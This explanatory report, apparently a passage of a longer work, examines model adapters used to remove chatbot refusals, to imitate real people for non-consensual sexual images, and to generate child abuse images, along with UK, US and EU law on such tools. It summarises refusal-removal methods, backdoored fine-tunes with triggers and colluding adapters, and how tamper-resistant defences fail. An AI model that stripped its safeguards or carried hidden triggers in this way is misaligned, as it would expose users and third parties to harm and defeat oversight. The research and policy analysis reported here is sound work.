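The two highest totals for whole models probably include some that were never modified to remove refusals. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", and the earliest models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* include GPT-J, which was released before developers routinely trained models to refuse. The download figures also differ. The average of 15,461 implies about 179 million downloads, four times the total that Sokhansanj found. In both cases, a few popular models account for much of the total. More recently, Enterprise DNA's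 *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* reported 552,026 downloads for a single modified model.

The growth in modified models is clearer than their total number. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original modified models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of a tool that automates the removal of refusals. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, cites research showing that models with an erased refusal direction now outnumber those modified in other ways. Adapters are therefore probably a minority of these files, although some of the full models may have an adapter merged into them.

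Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe prompts, such as requests for disinformation or help with a crime. The modified models complied at least partly 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Only 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense, and 0.6% were errors. The averages don't compare each modified model with its own original, so part of the gap may come from differences between base models. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the prompts. Compliance didn't depend on size, and a model with 14 billion weights complied more than many larger ones.

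### Customers who are not told

Someone who talks to another person's chatbot may not know that it uses a refusal-removing adapter, unlike someone who chose to run one at home. 10a Labs found 110 applications that linked models without refusals to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use them without technical knowledge. Some of these bots surely advertise the lack of refusals, but a business could also use such a model for an ordinary help desk without telling its customers.

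The business itself may not know. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on ordinary data sets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They gave each model 330 harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave an answer the worst possible score for harmfulness.

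| Training data | Llama-2-7b-Chat before | Llama-2-7b-Chat after | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | – | – |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models partly forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with it. Deliberately removing refusals had an even larger effect. Training on only ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, and training on 100 raised Llama's from 0.3% to 80.0%.

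The main Llama experiments changed all the weights, but there is no reason to think adapters are safer. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), models that can read images were less safe after LoRA than after full fine-tuning on the same data. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the harmful examples from the training data, so adapters may learn more from a few harmful examples.

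Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that uses a fine-tuned chatbot and trusts the original model's safety training. Its students could receive harmful answers even though nobody meant to remove refusals. The developer can test for lost refusals more easily than for a secret trigger. If an adapter makes a model answer 16.1% of harmful requests, a random sample of 20 such requests has about a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

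Such a test can still miss deliberate deception. When Qi and colleagues trained a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model gave the worst answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. Testing one adapter alone would also miss cases like the one in *Colluding LoRA*, where refusals disappear only when the adapter is combined with another.

A trainer who wants to keep a model's refusals can limit the damage in at least two ways, though someone who wants to remove them will use neither. One is to add examples of proper refusals to the training data. Adding 500 to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, 2024) proposes a repair that needs no training data. The method compares the model before and after safety training to find which directions that training changed,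 then projects some of the adapter's updates onto them. In Hsu's tests, this kept the model about as safe as the original even after training on purely malicious data.

### The dispute over removing refusals

People remove refusals for several reasons. Some find ordinary models too cautious, and security staff may need a model that will write attack code to test their own systems. Michigan Public also mentions police forces that might simulate a terrorist attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool that automated the removal, objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and warned that limiting unrestricted models to the powerful would "lock in power structure forever."

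A start-up has built a business on this demand by selling a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals for security testing, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The model still declines to write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so refusals can be removed selectively. The adapters in *Palette* likewise relax refusals only in chosen subjects. Selective removal is enough for a security team that needs a model to write attack code but not to encourage a bomber.

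Developers have limited control over a model once its weights are public. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen, two journalists, that GLM-5.3 was trained to reject malicious tasks and had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so a person who downloads them can run the model without the screening and monitoring. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute it. Meta's usage policy for Llama 2 prohibits a list of harmful uses. A licence can also forbid people from removing safeguards, but the developer can't observe what they do with a copy on their own computers.

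Opponents of removing refusals worry about terrorism and cybercrime. Michigan Public describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a forum user who recommended removing refusals to someone planning scam calls. Both cases are anecdotes, and an ordinary search might have given the same information. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, is more concerned about models that encourage an isolated person than about the information itself.

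Cyberattacks are a stronger case for concern because a capable model can carry out much of an attack itself. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the GLM-5.3 model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. That was close to the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two other recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

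There is little evidence yet of how much damage open models have done. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which had been out for more than a month. This weakens the case for banning open models, but a month is short, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on their own computer. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 1,643 applications built on modified models, and no person checked its judgments. It classified 411 as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve either honest or harmful purposes.

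Criminals with some skill can remove refusals themselves in minutes, so taking down a ready-made adapter would mainly stop people who can't or won't do that, possibly including Hunter's isolated person. Copies also limit what a takedown can achieve. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, usually on other people's accounts. Andy Arditi, whose research made the direct method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn."

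### Base models that resist removal

Developers could instead try to build base models that stay safe after someone changes the weights. In one approach, the developer simulates attempts to fine-tune the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. A related idea is a "self-destructing" model, which becomes hard to repurpose for harmful tasks.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that these defences rely on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. The model may have learned the necessary facts before its safety training began, and simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning, such as removing a refusal direction, can still bring those facts out. The paper's partial remedy is to simulate that removal during safety training, which made both the removal and harmful fine-tuning less successful.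 An attacker could still look for a method that the developer didn't simulate.

Lermen and colleagues had hoped for a guarantee that a model would at least resist adapters up to a certain rank. Such a guarantee would be demanding, because even one limited to the lowest possible rank would have to cover the rank-one edit.

Developers can filter dangerous material, such as text on making biological weapons, out of a model's pretraining data. Removing the model's refusals then reveals less, because the model has less dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 books. They resisted attacks better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. The exception was an attack on the model's internal state, which did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but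 not on another test format. Combining filtering with other safeguards gave stronger protection.

This is much better than safety training that ten examples can undo, but the researchers tried at most 300 million tokens, so their results don't show how the models would hold up against more. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing material into a prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. It is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks too, since the knowledge needed to find and exploit a software flaw overlaps heavily with what a programmer needs to fix one.

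## Adapters that imitate real people on Civitai and Hugging Face

The uploader of a likeness adapter usually names the real person in the title, so users know whom it imitates. Harm occurs when a user makes pictures that the person never agreed to, often sexual ones.

### How they spread

Most of these adapters appeared on Civitai, which opened in November 2022. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes the site's main novelty as an easy web interface with large sample images from each model. The company combined this with ratings, likes and comments. By August 2023 the site had an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month.

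In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models on Civitai that imitated real people. They collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check found that the tag almost always meant photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, four in five of them low-rank adapters, with 14.9 million downloads in total.

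Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the base model Flux came out, and reached nearly 2,400 in December, or about 77 a day. Some makers reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and many people have that many on a public social media account. Not all the targets were famous. Uploaders had tagged 1,165 of the models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one such model, but one had shared 975.

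Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using a different label. Their data covered 231,252 models on Civitai, including 221,304 adapters, of which 33,804 (15%) had a "person of interest" flag. They used three language models to interpret the titles and tags, and identified 8,243 different people. Actors were the most common group among both women and men, and adult performers came second among women. This method can identify only people with a public record, so it would miss a former girlfriend or a classmate.

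Wagner and Cetinic also examined the ratings of more than 40 million images on Civitai. The share rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This share doesn't measure sexual deepfakes, because the category seems to include everything above the mildest rating, such as revealing clothes, and Civitai already prohibited suggestive pictures of real people. It does show that the likeness adapters had an audience that increasingly posted images in this category.

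### Who they depict

Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. They judged whether each model imitated an identifiable person from its name and description. About 2,080 did. Nine in ten of these were on Civitai, and 96% depicted women.

Some Civitai users also offer rewards for imitations of real people. In 2023 the site introduced "bounties", which let users offer virtual currency to whoever best made the model or picture they wanted. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* mentions a request for a private person with no significant online presence. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found that 323 of the 4,847 requests they collected from October 2023 to January 2025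 were for real people. They counted a request as explicit if its example pictures had an adult rating or its text asked for adult content.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Number | Share depicting women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Most downloaded "Celebrity" models | 100 | 97% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Likeness models in the closer look | About 2,080 | 96% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Non-explicit paid requests | 299 | 89% |
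| Ghosh and colleagues | Explicit paid requests | 24 | 96% |

The last figure is 23 requests out of 24, so it is much less precise than the others.

Few people probably made these adapters for the money. Bounties of all kinds paid about $5 or $6 on average, and Hawkins and colleagues counted roughly $1,500 in total tips for the "Celebrity" models. Some requesters also paid privately, but neither study could measure those payments. Status may have mattered more, since Civitai had a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

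### What tags and descriptions can prove

A real name in the title is good evidence that a model imitates that person, but not of what pictures people make with it. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw". The last two counts may understate how many models were for explicit pictures, because Civitai's rules allowed a likeness model only if its sample pictures of the person weren't suggestive, so an uploader with a sexual purpose had a good reason not to state it. A model tagged "sexy" may not have been meant for explicit pictures, since the word could also describe an ordinary glamour photograph.

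Some model descriptions disclose the training data. One uploader explained that the training pictures were explicit, so the output tended to be explicit too. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) reports 16 models of social media personalities whose makers said they had trained on the person's own posts. For one model, the sources included the person's OnlyFans account.

It is harder to tell from an adapter's page whether the person it imitates consented. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on the pages they examined. That doesn't prove that any particular person refused, but it is very hard to believe that thousands of actresses and influencers all agreed and no uploader mentioned it.

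Download counts don't show how much an adapter is used either, because one person who downloads it may make thousands of pictures and another none. Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons.

The best evidence of use comes from outside the site. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes online groups that share sexual pictures made without consent. Their members downloaded a likeness adapter and an adapter for a sex act, then ran them together on their own or rented computers. A likeness adapter trained only on ordinary portraits can therefore help produce explicit pictures, and someone who tested it alone might find nothing wrong.

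### Why Civitai banned them

Civitai's first restrictions were narrow, and it enforced them poorly. It prohibited bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found such requests on the site afterwards. Civitai also had a standard notice for these pages to remind users that only work-safe pictures were allowed and to tell the person depicted how to request removal. The notice was missing from 14% of the non-explicit requests and 42% of the explicit ones.

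According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, pressure from payment companies then led Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content, stop people earning money from content depicting real people, and make that content harder to find. The card processor still cut Civitai off in May 2025, and the site announced that card payments would stop on 23 May.

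On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including fully clothed pictures and fan art of film characters that showed the actor's face. The company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. It also cited the EU's new AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law signed days earlier that covers intimate images published without consent.

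Civitai's need for a payment company explains the timing of its ban better than the laws do. Journalists had reported on the abuse since 2023, yet Civitai kept the models until it was about to lose card payments. The ban also covered far more than intimate images. However, the payment companies may have been reacting to the new laws, so the two causes aren't fully separate. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment companies.

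According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai made its main site work-safe in April 2026 and moved mature content to a second site, largely because of payment processors.

### Re-uploads to Hugging Face

Users began copying models when Civitai first warned of changes, before the ban. By late May 2025 more than 100 people had joined a Discord group to save them, but Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than the group expected. One member said "many thousands" could not be saved.

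In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people and that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the journalists a list of deleted models with their hashes. The copies on Hugging Face had titles such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users instead entered a model's old name, link or hash on a separate website, which returned sample pictures and a link to the copy.

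Hugging Face could probably have found many of these files with the same list. The archivists had a reason not to alter the files, since users could not have found altered files by their original hashes.

The company didn't answer 404 Media's questions. The following week, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models with openly pornographic file names, including one that used the likeness of a teenage-looking actress. A spokesperson said that Hugging Face was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent the models' addresses, the company removed some of them but left others up, and it didn't ban the accounts that had uploaded the most.

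Hugging Face's rules clearly prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent, but people differ on whether they prohibit other likeness adapters. Hawkins and colleagues quote a rule against content published without the consent of the people represented, which would cover nearly every likeness adapter. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited such models unless they were used for sexual or deceptive content. The disagreement doesn't matter for the models that Transformer found, because their file names showed that they were meant for sexual content.

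### Editing tools that need no adapter

By 2026, making a sexual picture of a real person often did not require a likeness adapter, because image-editing models can alter a single photograph of the victim. Hugging Face hosts many of these models in Spaces, small web applications that visitors can use without installing anything.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) asked the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with a plain request. Across popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task, only 3% had code to check the output for explicit content, and none checked what the user submitted. A language model reviewed the code, so the 3% figure may be slightly off.

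The researchers also set up their own editing Spaces and recorded visitors' requests for a week. Visitors got an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 650, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Nearly all of these targeted women, and some targeted children. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people.

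Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. The figure could also be too high, because the count removed only duplicates and may have included requests that people reworded and resubmitted after getting an error. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Even so, these requests were mostly about people the public wouldn't recognise, whereas most of Civitai's best-known likeness models depicted celebrities.

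AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publishing them. In August 2026, it said it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such pictures. Hugging Face could therefore use automated tests instead of waiting for complaints.

### Why inspecting the weights adds little

The detectors described earlier look for behaviour that an uploader has hidden from the user. A likeness adapter's name and sample pictures normally reveal its purpose, so even a perfect backdoor detector would miss the harm. The person it imitates cannot protect herself by choosing adapters carefully, because she is not the one who installs it. She may not learn that it exists until the pictures reach her.

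The disguised copies on Hugging Face are different because their pages hide their purpose from moderators. Even there, comparing hashes or generating a few pictures would be simpler than analysing the weights. Neither approach solves the problem of private people, though, because, as Maiberg points out, an automated system can't recognise someone who isn't well known. Analysing the weights may show that an adapter produces one particular face, but not whether the face belongs to a real person or whether that person agreed.

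### Consent, parody and public figures

Civitai's ban applies even to people who want an adapter of themselves, such as a model who sells AI-generated portraits. The company said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might allow some likeness models to return. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model.

Sites can't rely on an uploader's word about the person depicted. Ghosh and colleagues found three requests from people who said they wanted pictures of themselves. A fourth requester said the woman in the examples was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Nobody could check these claims, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny the one about her. A workable system would have to contact the person depicted, which would be slow for a free site but wouldn't stop someone who wants an adapter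 of their own face.

Parody is the best argument against a complete ban, though satire was a small part of the demand. Two of the deleted models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well use them to mock or criticise him. But none of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models was of an individual politician. Of those models, 98 depicted actors, musicians, adult performers or internet personalities, and the other two covered mixed groups of people.

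A site could therefore allow models of politicians without restoring much of what Civitai removed. But anyone who downloads an adapter made for satire can also use it to make pornography, and female politicians would be the obvious targets. People don't consent to that by being famous. An actress has to put up with criticism and caricature, and an adult performer has agreed to appear in particular films, but neither has agreed to let strangers make any sexual picture they like.

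### Whether bans reduce harm or move it

Nobody appears to have measured how many sexual deepfakes people made before and after Civitai's ban, so the evidence is about how easy the adapters are to get. The ban seems to have made them harder to get, at least at first. The copies that 404 Media found were roughly a tenth of the deleted models, and people needed an extra website to find them. In a Telegram channel that Maiberg quotes, one prolific maker of non-consensual pictures complained that the removals "really affect me". But the archivists were still adding copies, and nobody can take back the millions of files that users had already downloaded.

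Wang and colleagues offer broader evidence that models move to other sites when rules tighten. Across eight sites, they counted 23,947 image models up to May 2026 whose makers advertised a use that at least one major site restricts. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site. By 2026 the archive listed 997 models that Civitai had removed. Meanwhile, the number of new models advertised for restricted uses on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

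These figures are weak evidence about the ban on likeness models, which came only in the last days of May. Only 935 of the models imitated real people, while most were for sexual content or copyrighted characters. Wang and colleagues searched for a limited set of keywords and would have missed a model titled only with a woman's name, so the 935 isn't evidence of a collapse from 34,439. The archive copies its entries from other sites, so the sudden batch in April may have come from archivists saving files rather than makers moving to another site.

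The copying depends on fairly few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. Closing those accounts would probably do more than deleting files one at a time as journalists report them, although the owners could open new ones. It would not stop a woman's colleague from putting her holiday photograph into an editing tool.

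## Criminal law on models made to produce child abuse images

In the UK it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, even if an AI model generated it. But the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May 2026, described models that offenders had tuned to produce such images as "not currently illegal". The Act creates an offence that covers these models, but it had not come into force by late August.

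### What the UK offence covers

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. It will be an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or for "facilitating the creation of" them. It will also be an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone has used it to make an image.

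CSA images include indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which only look like photographs. Realistic AI pictures count as pseudo-photographs. In most of the UK the term also includes some images that don't look like photographs, such as drawings. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains versions for Northern Ireland and Scotland, which differ in a few details.

| | England and Wales | Northern Ireland | Scotland |
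|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Includes prohibited images that don't look like photographs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prison sentence that puts the offender on the sex offenders' register | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Who decides when the offence starts | UK government | Northern Ireland's Department of Justice | Scottish Ministers |

A court can impose a prison sentence, a fine or both. The offence also covers acts committed abroad by British nationals and UK companies. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is also guilty.

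### Whether an adapter is a generator

The Act seems to cover adapters, even though an adapter can't make an image without a base model. Its definition of a "thing" includes "information in electronic form", which describes an adapter file. A defendant might argue that only the base model is a generator, but "facilitating the creation of" images is enough. No court has ruled on this wording, but it is hard to see how an adapter trained for this purpose could fall outside it.

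The Act's separate offence for tools that make fake intimate images, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making, adapting or supplying a thing "for use as a generator" of such images. That wording would give someone charged over an adapter more room to argue that the adapter isn't a generator by itself.

Merging an abusive adapter into a base model wouldn't avoid the child abuse offence. Whoever merges them has adapted the model for the prohibited use, so the merged model is also a CSA image-generator. The original base model isn't one if its developer made it for general use, even though offenders can misuse it.

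Read literally, "information in electronic form" could cover much more than models, including a set of ordinary photographs that someone collected to train an abusive adapter, or a saved list of prompts. Possessing a "paedophile manual" is already a separate offence in the UK, and the Act extends it to guidance on creating CSA images, though that change had not taken effect by late August either.

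### What each side has to prove

A maker is guilty only if they made or adapted the thing "for use for" creating CSA images or helping to create them. This is a test of purpose, but the Act doesn't require that purpose to be the only one or the main one. An adapter that someone built for both legal pornography and abuse images would apparently qualify.

For possession and supply, the relevant purpose may be someone else's. If the maker built an adapter for abuse, the prosecution doesn't need to prove that a downloader intended to use it. The downloader has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. They also have a defence if someone sent it to them without being asked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

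In English law, the word "prove" normally means that the defendant must show that their account is more likely than not to be true, although courts sometimes interpret such wording more leniently to protect the presumption of innocence. Parliament chose a lighter burden elsewhere in the Act, for people charged with deterring someone from reporting child abuse. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

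### When it takes effect

According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, the Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The generator offence wasn't among them. It starts in England and Wales on a day the government sets by regulations, under the commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The official text still marked all three versions of the offence as "prospective" on 25 August. Later regulations may have changed this, so anyone relying on the offence would need to check.

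A new offence doesn't apply to things people did before it began, so someone who trained an abusive adapter in 2025 could not be guilty under section 46A of making it. But they would be guilty of possessing it if they still had the file when the offence began.

### Testing without committing a crime

When a company tests whether its image model can produce child abuse images, a successful test creates an illegal image. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were legally blocked from this testing or faced significant legal risk. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check that a repair had worked.

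The government's first draft allowed ministers to authorise testing only for child abuse material. Hanson's amendments added extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. Hanson presented the change to the Lords on 27 November as a defence for "authorised persons" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The resulting power, in section 111 of the Act, could let a tester investigate whether someone built a suspicious adapter to create prohibited material, or check whether an ordinary model can create it. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it and withdraw it. Regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

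This power has been in force since 29 June, but it protects a tester only after the government has made regulations that create the defence and then authorised that tester. An independent researcher can't rely on good intentions and a careful procedure.

The generator offence also has its own defences, which don't require authorisation. One protects anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, anywhere in the world. Others cover the security services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. A researcher building a tool to find abusive adapters could probably use the crime-prevention defence for possessing those adapters. Generating images is riskier because it falls under the Protection of Children Act 1978, whose similar defence applies only if making the image was necessary.

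### The evidence that offenders use such models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to remove them, supplied most of the public evidence. According to the government's factsheet, the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up 26,385% from 2024. That increase implies only 13 videos in 2024, so it reflects how new the videos were more than their share of all abuse material. The IWF later found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

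These figures count pictures and videos, which may have come from ordinary models, purpose-built ones or editing tools. They also depend on where analysts looked and what people reported. They show a growing problem, but not how much of it comes from fine-tuned models.

The IWF found one anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 different named victims of child sexual abuse. Such models are hard to explain as general tools that somebody happened to misuse. The factsheet doesn't give the number of adapters among them or how often people downloaded them. The government also reports that offenders sell tuned models to one another for significant profits, but gives no figure.

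### The United States

US federal law prohibits sexual images of real children, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from them, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate statute covers obscene images of children, including drawings. No federal statute appears to prohibit making or possessing a model itself.

A prosecutor could argue that an adapter is a "visual depiction", which federal law defines to include stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". The definition fits a compressed photograph well, because a computer recovers one particular picture from it. An adapter fits less well, because it produces nothing without a base model and can then contribute to any number of different pictures. The argument seems to be untested, and a court would have to read the definition very broadly to accept it.

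Conspiracy and aiding charges are more promising. If a maker agrees with a customer to produce illegal images, both may be guilty of conspiracy even if the adapter doesn't work. If the maker intentionally helps someone who goes on to produce such images, the maker may be guilty of aiding that crime. Because these charges require proof of an agreement or intent to help, they are hardest to use against someone who uploads a file for strangers, has no contact with them and doesn't say what it is for.

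At least one state has gone further. In 2025 Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce technology designed specifically to create or help create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is close to the British offence, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

The US Constitution also makes a broad federal ban on these models harder to write. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, partly because they could be made without involving a real child. Obscene images remain illegal to produce and distribute, but an older ruling protects the possession of obscene material at home. A law against possessing a tool that makes images only of invented children would probably face the same objection. A law limited to models of identifiable children would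 be easier to defend.

### The European Union

EU law already requires member states to criminalise realistic sexual images of children. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a revised directive that would cover AI-generated material more clearly. The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2025, also covered AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse.

The word "primarily" would make the EU rule narrower than the British offence. An adapter built mostly for legal pornography, and only secondarily for abuse images, might fall outside the EU rule but not the UK one. But the narrower wording would also give prosecutors less reason to pursue makers of general-purpose tools.

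Parliament's position needs the agreement of the member states' governments to become law, and each country must then write the directive into its own criminal code. After the first half of 2026, the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

### Prosecutions so far

Prosecutors have so far relied on laws about images and about abuse itself. In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man in 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children, allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, and with sending obscene material to a minor. None of the charges was for possessing the model. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the image possession charge under the ruling that protects private possession of obscene material at home, but let the others proceed, and the government appealed.

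An English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison in October 2024. He had used commercial 3D software with AI features to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, often for paying customers. His convictions included making and distributing images and encouraging others to rape children. The sentence was far above the five-year maximum for the generator offence, which shows that existing law could already severely punish someone who made images and encouraged abuse.

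Neither case depended on a custom model. There appears to be no publicly reported conviction anywhere for making or possessing such a model, rather than the images. No one could have been convicted of the UK offence before it came into force.

### Four people under the UK offence

If the offence is in force, someone in England who trains an adapter to produce abuse images is guilty as soon as they have made it, even if they keep it on their own computer and never generate a picture. If they trained it on abuse images, they could already be charged with possessing those. The new offence matters most when the training pictures were legal, because the police might otherwise have no crime to charge until someone generated an image.

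Suppose someone publishes an adapter for adult pornography, and a few users make abuse images with it. The publisher didn't make it for that purpose, so the later misuse doesn't turn it into a CSA image-generator. A user who retrains it to make abuse images has adapted it and is guilty, as is anyone who knowingly downloads the new version. The original publisher could still be guilty of assisting a crime, a separate offence in English law, if they know how particular users intend to misuse the adapter and keep helping them. An advertisement that hints at children would be strong evidence that the stated adult purpose was false.

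The third person downloads an abusive adapter and never runs it. That makes no difference, because they still possess it. Their best defence is that they did not know its purpose. This would be credible if the page had a title such as "Test model" and gave no other clue, but much less credible if the name or sample images made the purpose obvious.

Taken literally, the Act gives no period of grace to someone who downloads a model and later learns that it was made to produce child abuse images. The ignorance defence no longer covers them once they know what they have, and the defence that allows a reasonable time to delete the file applies only if they were sent it without asking for it. However, prosecutors would be unlikely to charge someone who deleted or reported the file at once.

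A university researcher who collects thousands of public adapters to look for abusive ones can't easily claim to have had no cause to suspect them, since the project is based on the suspicion that some are abusive. Scanning only the weights, as Africa and colleagues did, avoids creating illegal images but still requires a copy of the adapter. The researcher would therefore need the crime-prevention defence or an authorisation. The US federal law on possessing child abuse images has a defence for someone who has fewer than three and promptly destroys or reports them, but this is little help to someone who tests models systematically.

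### Whether possession of the tool should be a crime

The case for the offence is strong when an adapter has no plausible innocent use. One file can produce unlimited images, so an offender can delete them after viewing and make more the next day. If the police can charge only for images, they may have to leave an adapter made to depict a named victim with its owner. The file's existence also harms the victim, because it lets any stranger create new abuse images of her, however few the police recover.

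Critics can reasonably object that the offence reaches people who have harmed nobody and never intended to. The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse. But courts apply the Act, not the factsheet, and the wording of the offence doesn't include "specifically". The purpose test should protect the developer of a general image model. It offers less protection to someone who possesses a file made by another person, because whether the file is illegal depends on the maker's purpose.

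Purpose can also be hard to establish from the file. A parent might train an adapter on photographs of their daughter to illustrate a birthday story, and an offender might train a nearly identical one on the same photographs to produce abuse images. Investigators couldn't tell which maker had a criminal purpose by scanning the weights. They would need evidence from messages, search histories, other files or the way the maker advertised the adapter. The parent is innocent under the Act, but a police force that relied too heavily on automated scans could put them through a frightening investigation.

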